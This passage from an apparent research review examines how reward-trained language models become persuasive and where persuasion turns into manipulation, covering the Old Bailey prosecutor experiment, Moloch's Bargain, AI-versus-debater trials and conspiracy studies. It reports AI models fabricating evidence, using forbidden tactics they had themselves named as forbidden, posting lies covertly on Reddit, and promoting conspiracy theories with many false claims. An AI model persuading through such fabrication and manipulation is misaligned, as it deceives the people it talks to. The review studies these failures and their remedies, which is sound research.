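The researchers combined these belief rewards with a reward for the listener's final decision and a separate model's score of the persuader's strategy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a larger Qwen3 listener, then tested it on 120 new scenarios.

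| Persuader | Full acceptance | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without training for this task | 25.8% | 31.7% |
| Trained on the final decision | 24.2% | 49.2% |
| Trained on the decision and strategy score | 35.8% | 39.2% |
| Trained on belief rewards alone | 19.2% | 35.8% |
| Trained on all three | 52.5% | 17.5% |

Adding belief rewards raised full acceptance by 16.7 percentage points over the strongest version without them, which already used the strategy score. With both, full acceptance was 28.3 points higher than with training on the decision alone.

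Belief rewards help partly because the training algorithm learns by comparing four attempts at the same scenario. Without belief rewards, all four attempts earned the same outcome reward in 21% of cases, which left the algorithm nothing to learn from. With them, the attempts could usually still be distinguished by how much closer each had brought the listener to agreement.

The belief score is still a proxy, and giving it too much weight lowered acceptance. When Liu and colleagues doubled its weight, the best version won full acceptance in only 30% of scenarios, even though listeners ended up just as favourable towards the proposal. Asking about a listener's concerns raised the belief score most but had no clear effect on acceptance. Explaining who would do what, and by when, raised acceptance the most and the belief score the least.

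The trained persuader also did well against two commercial models it hadn't trained with. Across 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time, compared with 52% for the listener used in training. The best untrained persuader won full acceptance from Luna 38% of the time and from Haiku 28% of the time.

But all three listeners followed the same written rules, such as ending the conversation if the persuader kept repeating the same points. The persuader's instructions included matching advice, such as asking about concerns before arguing. The test therefore shows that the skill transfers between listener models that follow the same rules. Liu and colleagues did not test their persuader on people, and they describe transfer to humans as an open question.

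### Moloch's Bargain

Training against simulated listeners can also make a model less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages. (One of the characters was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.)

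The researchers trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the reasons audience members gave. The win rate is the share of contests a trained model won against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, checked about 1,000 messages of each kind for problems.

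| Task | Model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading pitch | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading pitch | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Figure not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Figure not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Figure not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |
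| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Figure not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The problems increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay faithful to their sources. El and Zou call this pattern Moloch's Bargain, meaning that models gain competitive success but become less aligned.

The paper's summary makes the change sound larger than it was. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row. The test for disinformation was also narrow, since it counted any figure missing from the source. In one example, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. That is an error, but "disinformation" usually suggests something worse. Llama made three or four more misleading sales pitches per 1,000, which could easily be chance.

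The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the characters' life stories with facts such as age, sex and income, the models still won more contests. Misleading pitches and populist language still became more common on average, but invented figures in campaign statements did not.

### Do people respond in the same way?

El and Zou tested one of their trained models, the Llama model in the first row of the table, on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one by this model and one by its untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation.

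The test with human participants is the best evidence in these studies that training against a simulated audience can improve a model's appeal to people, but it covers only one model and one task. Participants chose between product descriptions and spent no money. The statistical analysis treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Participants also couldn't compare the descriptions with the original product information. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalise fabrication. They did not run a human test of the campaign statements or social media posts.

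Other research suggests the match may not hold more widely. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with records of whether it had. Every model's judgements agreed only slightly with those records. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A model trained to persuade such a listener might learn to cite more authorities when a fresh argument would work better on people.

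GPT-4's success at predicting the results of survey experiments doesn't remove this doubt, because training needs a listener that can rank several arguments for the same claim.

Language models may also give in too easily. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o initially answered 56% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. After three rounds of misleading persuasion, it was right on only 27%. When persuaded towards the right answer, it corrected 85% of its mistakes. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may be harder to sway. But if a simulated listener gives in to persistence, training a model to persuade it will reward persistence, which might only annoy a real person.

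Developers could try to make the simulated listeners behave more like people. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave simulated listeners several rules for updating beliefs, including biased ones, and found that persuaders trained on the mixture did better even against GPT-5-mini. Since GPT-5-mini is also a model, the result does not establish that these persuaders would be better at persuading people.

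A simulated listener doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, as Meta's weak reward model for advertisements showed. But Meta's model was trained on real clicks, whereas some of a simulated listener's errors come from differences between models and people. A persuader trained for long enough may learn to exploit those errors. A sensible developer would train in simulation and regularly check the results on real people. This would take far fewer people than training on them directly, though each check would still have to wait for people to respond.

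The gap matters less if the real listener is also a program. El and Zou point out that people may increasingly leave their shopping to AI assistants, which would read sales pitches for them. A seller could then train its model against the same kind of assistant that will decide whether to buy.

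## How persuasive is AI today compared with skilled people?

Most of the models trained on simulated listeners were small, and few were tested on people. The best evidence on how AI compares with skilled people comes from larger commercial models that the experimenters did not train. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave such models written instructions and compared them with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The team released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November, adding a follow-up survey and changing the title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

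### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners recruited online. The team registered its plans in advance. The first three experiments used the same before-and-after ratings as the 2025 experiments on political opinions. Listeners had a text chat, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who argued for a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was human.

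The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. They all received the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to use facts and evidence. The human persuaders came from four groups.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Prizes and bonuses | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
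| 87 tournament winners | £24 | Up to £1,000, plus about £8 per conversation | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | Up to £1,000, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Up to £1,000 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 laypeople who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies that everyone argued about. The canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Debaters and tournament winners could earn a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50.

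AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points, and it led on all ten policies. Its lead was larger among listeners who initially opposed the policy.

The averages might have hidden a few people who could beat the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in those experiments. Most people had fewer than about 20 conversations, and the statistical model pulled their estimates towards their group's average, which could hide an unusually persuasive person. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If everyone had been as good as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly higher by chance.

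Some of the rules probably slowed the human persuaders down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker texting voters, by contrast, can keep a file of prepared answers. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and a friend or family doctor might do much better.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI down

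In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. These debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

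After the coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained about 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI tested alongside them by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it.

Slowing the AI down worked better. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The researchers then made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds and write about 51 words. The models often didn't keep to the word limit, so the researchers reset the target each day to bring the overall average closer to the debaters'. For example, if the AI had averaged 60 words halfway through, compared with the debaters' 54, the next target would be 48.

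Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted version.

Listeners were randomly assigned to the restricted AI, so the restrictions must have caused most or all of that drop. But the restrictions changed both the length of the replies and the wait for them, so it is unclear how much each mattered. A longer reply has room for more facts, fuller explanations and answers to more of the listener's objections. Outside an experiment, people who use AI to persuade have no reason to slow it down.

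### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than skilled people mainly because it can put more information into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Listeners rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as much, and they found the restricted AI more human.

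The researchers also compared 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI. The average number of claims a group made, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were (R² = 0.89). On this scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

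The figure was 75% for accurate claims alone. The drop may mean that some of the persuasion came from false claims. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

An R² of 0.89 is high, but it comes from 13 averages, and anything that rises with the number of claims would fit them almost as well. The groups that made more claims also tended to write more words, and the AI groups replied faster. The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI, which made 12 claims per conversation, even though the figures for their improvement imply that they made between four and five. If the number of claims were the whole explanation, the AI should have won.

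Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations between chatbots and Americans for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The most persuasive were those in which the chatbot urged some action, such as calling a state representative. But chatbots may urge action only once the listener has started to agree, so this correlation doesn't show that urging action persuades people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that flattery was the strategy most associated with success when advisers argued for answers to reasoning questions.

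A proper test would randomly vary the number of claims and keep everything else the same, which is hard. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, gave its AI several instructions. The AI made 26 claims per conversation under the standard instruction, 33 when told to use only facts and 7 when told to use no facts. But the no-facts instruction also ruled out reasoning and alternative explanations, and it made the conversations a third shorter. Another instruction asked for the shortest replies that would still persuade. It halved the number of words but cut the claims by only a third, so it comes closer to separating length from information.

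Even if facts change people's attitudes, they may not change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an information-heavy strategy was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition.

### Donations, and what remained months later

For the fourth experiment, the researchers chose a task that suited the human persuaders. They worked with AppcoUK, a British canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to raise money for the charity by text chat. Afterwards, listeners could donate any part of their £1 participation bonus. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

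Talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 points, or about 21p, compared with a chat about something else, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6p. (The June version gave 17.2p and 6.4p.) Listeners also rated Claude higher on seven qualities that might encourage giving, although its instructions mentioned only one of them. The higher ratings may partly reflect people's tendency to rate everything about a conversation more highly when they enjoy it.

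The donations were real but very small, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that the result would carry over to ordinary giving. Handing over part of a bonus that arrived minutes ago is easier than giving £50 from a bank account. Having to type may also have made the canvassers less persuasive, since so much of their experience comes from talking to people.

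In September 2026, the researchers invited all the listeners to a follow-up survey. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 to keep or give away, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on what they gave. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't.

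A company that trained a model on opinions measured straight after a chat would therefore reward an effect nearly seven times as large as the one that lasts. This difference matters less to a charity, which keeps the donation even if the donor loses enthusiasm.

### Differences between models

Chen and colleagues compared AI with political advertisements rather than with people in conversation. They ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025, using seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the models raised support for the side they argued for by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The researchers based that estimate on an earlier study because a technical fault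 had replaced the advertisement with a blank page.

The format explains some of this, because the advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chat contained over 600 words from the AI and gave it several chances to answer objections. But a campaign can show the same video to millions of people, most of whom would never agree to such a chat.

The models also differed from one another. The table shows their effects in the November experiment, in percentage points, averaged over both issues.

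| Model | Told simply to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These estimates have standard errors of between 2 and 5 points, so many of the gaps could be due to chance. But in August, with slightly older models, Claude was also the most persuasive overall, and the instruction to use information also made OpenAI's model less persuasive. The GPT-5 drop is surprising because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had found that the same instruction usually helped. GPT-5 with the simple instruction did as well as Claude with the more detailed one, so a comparison that gives every model the same instruction can rank them wrongly. The OpenAI models that faced the debaters all had the information instruction, so they may have been less persuasive than they could have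 been.

### Is poor feedback holding AI back?

AI has quickly become more persuasive relative to people. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4's written messages on American political issues were about as persuasive as those of human experts. Linch cites a 2025 review of seven studies that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people.

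In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, persuaders tried to steer people towards a chosen quiz answer. People went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders, who could earn money by succeeding, 59.9% of the time. Claude's advantage was larger when it argued for wrong answers. However, its influence faded during the quiz, while the humans' did not. In the more recent experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed the advice of language models 83% of the time and that of other participants 65% of the time.

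These studies used different tasks and different human opponents, so they can't show how fast AI is improving. But they give no sign that AI is stuck below the level of skilled people at short written arguments.

These results also don't show that measuring persuasion made AI good at it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train their models to persuade, so the models' general abilities and a good instruction may explain the whole result. AI may have won largely because it can recall many facts and write clearly at high speed, which helps in a 14-minute text chat. Developers can test factual recall far more easily than persuasiveness.

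Newer models may keep gaining in this way. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, given the same persuasive instruction that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had used, made about 2.9 times as many claims per message as the models in their 2025 study. The 2026 researchers think the newer model is the most likely reason, but they did not test this.

General ability can't be the only thing that makes a model persuasive. Grok 4 scored very well on a difficult academic exam when it came out, but it was the least persuasive model in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Differences in how companies train their models may explain such results. For instance, some companies train on users' approval, which could make a model more persuasive as a side effect, but they don't publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

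Poor feedback may limit the human experts more than the AI. After years of competition, the elite debaters were only 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople. Debaters learn from judges' decisions about who argued better, but they seldom find out whether anyone in the audience changed their mind. Political professionals get so little feedback that they can barely predict which messages will work.

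The coaching tool showed debaters how far their listeners had moved, but each debater had only about 20 conversations to learn from. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier illustration, a debater who tried two approaches in ten conversations each would measure the difference between them with a standard error of 6.7 points. Two sensible approaches probably differ by much less than that, so the debater would mostly be responding to chance variation. A company with millions of conversations could detect much smaller differences.

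If that is right, human experts are easier to beat at persuasion than at chess, where players have learned from clear wins and losses for centuries. But a severe bottleneck is still hard to reconcile with the restricted AI's performance. Without its advantage in speed and length, it tied with coached champion debaters who had spent hours preparing to beat it.

Laboratory tests may understate what AI can do when nobody restrains it. Linch describes two tests based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments, the model scored better than about 78% of human contributors. In a covert experiment on the forum itself, researchers from Zurich found that it did better than 98%, but its posts included lies, such as one account's claim to be a victim of rape.

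Linch nevertheless puts AI between a typical person and a typical professional in overall persuasive ability, which includes building relationships, running mass campaigns and inventing ideologies. Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world than to the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees the same gap between experimental results and real-world influence. The gap could mean that AI lags at slower kinds of persuasion because feedback on them takes months or years. AI companies and campaigns may also have had trouble getting people to sit through a long argument with a chatbot, which would create a gap however skilled the AI was.

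## Why can a reward for results not tell rational persuasion from manipulation?

In the covert experiment on ChangeMyView, some of the AI's posts contained lies, but a score based on changed minds would give those posts as much credit as honest ones that changed as many minds. A developer who wants to reward only honest persuasion therefore also has to decide what counts as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that.

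### Five accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups. One group defines it as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest case would be a subliminal message such as "Drink Coke", if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But this definition is too narrow to cover nagging and guilt trips, which don't bypass reason so completely because the target can think about them. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, but that includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulative.

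On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or some other faulty state of mind, as Iago does to Othello. This account has difficulty explaining peer pressure, which can work without any trick. The pressure account explains it better. In one of its standard examples, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option, but takes it because refusing would be awkward. Noggle's own theory is that trickery and pressure both work by causing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgement.

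*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. In one of its examples, someone gets their partner to clean the house by falsely saying that their mother is coming to visit. On this account, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it tries to influence customers without their noticing.

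Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues would call an open guilt trip a failed attempt at manipulation. Klenk replies that whether the father manipulated his daughter shouldn't depend on how alert she was.

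Klenk proposes that someone acts manipulatively when two conditions hold:

1. They use some method to get another person to do, think or feel something.
2. They disregard whether the method reveals any reasons the other person has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election. Klenk argues that she manipulates the voters even if everything she tells them is true. He also considers YouTube's "watch next" recommendations manipulative, because the system doesn't choose videos for the reasons a viewer might have to watch them.

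A language model trained only on an outcome reward also fits this description, even if its messages are honest. The account may therefore be too broad to be useful to a developer. Klenk himself says that it needs a practical test and that too many generative AI systems could count as manipulative under it.

To apply each account to a message, someone would have to answer a different question.

| Account | What they would have to find out |
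|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Did the message work without the listener thinking it over? |
| Trickery | Did it create a false belief or an inappropriate emotion? |
| Pressure | Did it make refusing costly or awkward? |
| Hidden influence | Could the listener easily have noticed how it worked? |
| Indifference | Did the persuader choose it because it gave good reasons? |

These questions are all about how the message worked or why the persuader chose it. We can't answer any of them just by knowing that a listener's belief rose from 40 to 48 on a 100-point scale.

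Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often better to pick out the feature that seems wrong and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. For example, a developer can forbid invented evidence without first defining manipulation.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish process harms, which come from how the persuasion works, from outcome harms, which come from its results. An honest argument might persuade someone to invest in a business that then fails, which is an outcome harm without a process harm. A lie that gets a smoker to quit has a good outcome, but it still damages the smoker's autonomy.

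An outcome reward measures whether the listener moved in the direction the persuader wanted, and the investor and the smoker both did. Despite its name, it doesn't measure outcome harms either.

### Why the reward is blind

Let Δ(m) be the average change in belief that a message m produces. If the reward depends only on that change, it has the form

R(m) = f(Δ(m))

When an honest message and a dishonest one have the same effect, they earn the same reward, whatever function f maps effects to rewards. Collecting more data or measuring beliefs more accurately doesn't help, because neither adds information about how the message worked.

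The reward cannot distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, but that does not mean it favours manipulation. If listeners usually noticed lies and resented them, the same reward would train a model to be honest. Training favours manipulation only if manipulative messages work better than honest ones or are easier for the model to find.

Rewarding results can produce a model that mostly fabricates, even if fabrications never receive a higher reward than honest arguments. Suppose 8% of a model's drafts contain a convincing fabrication, 2% contain an equally convincing honest argument, and the rest persuade nobody. If training makes both kinds of successful draft more common at the same rate until the failures disappear, the model will end up fabricating 80% of the time.

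### How large must a penalty be?

The obvious remedy is to have an auditor, human or AI, read the messages and subtract a penalty whenever it flags one as dishonest. Suppose an honest message moves belief by 6 points and a fabricated one by 8. The auditor flags 50% of fabricated messages but also, by mistake, 10% of honest ones. If the penalty is P points, the average rewards are

honest: 6 − 0.1 × P

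fabricated: 8 − 0.5 × P

Honesty pays better once 0.4 × P is more than 2, so the penalty must exceed 5 points. In general,

P > extra effect of fabrication / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With a penalty of 6, for example, honest messages earn 5.4 on average and fabricated ones earn 5. The auditor can therefore miss half of all fabrications and still make honesty the better strategy.

With a worse auditor, the penalty must be much larger. If the auditor caught only 16% of fabrications, the penalty would have to exceed 33 points. But with a penalty of 35, false alarms would reduce the average reward for an honest message to 2.5 points. A bland message that moved belief by only 3 points and never set off the auditor would earn more, so the model would learn to write bland messages.

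Some messages are also misleading without containing anything false. If one of these moves belief by 7 points, more than an honest message does, and the auditor flags it no more often, no penalty is large enough to make the honest message earn a higher reward.

### The Old Bailey experiment

In earlier experiments, models that competed for simulated customers became slightly less accurate, and models trained on simulated users' approval learned to deceive some of those users. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, published in October 2026, examines more closely the methods a model learns when rewarded for changing a listener's belief.

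Boyi Wei and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton University used records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played a juror. After each of three rounds of argument, the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor could check whether the prosecutor had made something up.

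The researchers trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100. The reward was the total change in the juror's stated probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The researchers also instructed the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but they did not reward honesty.

Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, 100 steps of training raised the average change from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.90. Meanwhile, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

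In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the trial took place long before surveillance video existed.

The larger Qwen model also checked each transcript for 42 persuasion tactics, 11 of which the researchers classed as misaligned. These included misrepresenting real evidence, making threats, misstating the burden of proof and telling the juror what to believe. After training, prosecutors used over 25% more kinds of misaligned tactics per trial. The smaller model used false information in 73% of trials when it trained against a neutral juror who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials when it trained against the stubborn juror.

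Honest tactics could also earn high rewards. The researchers analysed 8,800 transcripts, adjusting for differences between cases, models and instructions. Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in belief. But logical argument was also associated with larger changes. The models may therefore have shifted towards fabrication partly because it was easier to find, not only because it worked better.

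The models' false claims weren't always deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether their invented claims were true, the trained models were worse than the untrained ones at recognising the inventions, and worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. The reward was the same whether a false claim was a lie or a mistake.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that the researchers told the juror that everything the prosecutor revealed was true, though it might be only part of the evidence. A real juror would probably ask to see the handwritten note. The results show what training can produce when the listener trusts the persuader and can't check anything, but they don't show how well the same inventions would work on people.

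### What the remedies cost

Wei and colleagues also tested several ways to make the prosecutors more honest. Each pair of figures in the table lists the smaller model's result first, then the larger model's.

| Remedy | Reduction in misaligned tactics | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| List the permitted and forbidden tactics in the instructions | 6% and 14%, before reinforcement learning | Faded during training |
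| Also fine-tune on honest examples written by GPT-5.4 mini | 45% and 16%, before reinforcement learning | Mostly faded during training |
| List the tactics and penalise each misaligned one | 57% and 55% | Change in belief grew by only 27% and 26% |
| Combine the list, the examples and the penalty | 72% and 61% | Change in belief grew by 31% and 49% |
| Train the model to recognise fabrications | Almost none | The model spotted fabrications almost perfectly but kept making them |

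Training without any of these remedies had increased the change in belief by about 76% and 132%, so the penalty removed much of the gain in persuasiveness. Combining the penalty with honest examples recovered some of that gain, especially for the larger model. The combined method's balance between persuasiveness and honesty was comparable to that of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5.

The penalty was large, subtracting 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each misaligned tactic, as much as the prosecutor could gain by raising the probability of guilt by 30 percentage points. Even so, the penalty reduced distortions, such as false information, less than it reduced coercive tactics.

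Instructions alone stopped working because breaking them still earned more reward. In some transcripts, the model correctly identified the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway. Teaching a model to recognise fabrications has a similar weakness, since knowing that a claim is false doesn't reduce the reward for making it.

The auditor was fairly reliable. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of them, or 91% for the six most common misaligned tactics. They were checking the auditor's verdicts rather than judging the transcripts independently, which may have raised the agreement. The auditor also both imposed the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the improvement could come from the prosecutors learning what it tended to miss.

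A prosecutor could also pass the audit and still be manipulative on some of the philosophers' accounts, because the permitted tactics included time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which uses small cues to influence people, often without their awareness.

### Does the truth have an advantage with people?

Real listeners have other sources of knowledge and can be suspicious of a persuader. If this made them much harder to mislead than to inform, an outcome reward would favour honesty even without an audit.

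Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false.

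The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the AI's relevant claims that were false when it was promoting a theory. Except in the third row, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
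| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The first two rows show no clear advantage for either side, so a developer who rewarded GPT-4o for the size of the change would have given it about the same reward for misleading people as for correcting them. Very large changes were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. But people thought the AI's arguments were stronger, and said they learned more, when it was promoting the theory.

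The third row comes closest to testing whether dishonest methods work better. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by more than half when it was promoting a conspiracy theory, but made no clear difference when it was arguing against one. Part of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even when it argued for the theory as instructed, it had 64% of its usual effect.

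Lying therefore seems to help most when the persuader has a weak case. A company that trains a model to argue for whatever its customers want would reward fabrication mainly when the facts are against the customer. In the Old Bailey experiment, fabrication was also more common with the juror who was harder to convince, although the evidence was the same for both jurors.

However, models that make more false claims are not always more persuasive. Gemini made the largest share of false claims but was less effective at promoting theories than Claude, whose share was less than half as large. GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Its conversations lowered belief by 14 points even when the researchers had told it to raise belief.

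*Just the Facts*, a November 2026 study of people who already believed a conspiracy theory, helps to explain why honest arguments can be so effective. A standard conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief by 10.9 points, compared with only 3.8 points when the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. Warning people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did telling the AI to inform rather than persuade.

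These results look like rational persuasion, since the effect depended on evidence and persisted when people were warned of the AI's aim. The warning might still have weakened the effect somewhat, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half the standard effect.

Costello and colleagues argue that false claims can persuade through the same mechanism if they look like facts, because people can't check them during the conversation. If they are right, the fact that evidence persuades people won't protect them from a persuader that makes its evidence up.

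The advantage also depends on which result the developer measures. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post against it rose by 22 percentage points. Conversations promoting a theory had much less effect on what people were willing to publish, even when they changed private beliefs just as much. A reward based on public posts would therefore favour the truth more than one based on private beliefs, at least on this subject.

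### What could a developer measure as well?

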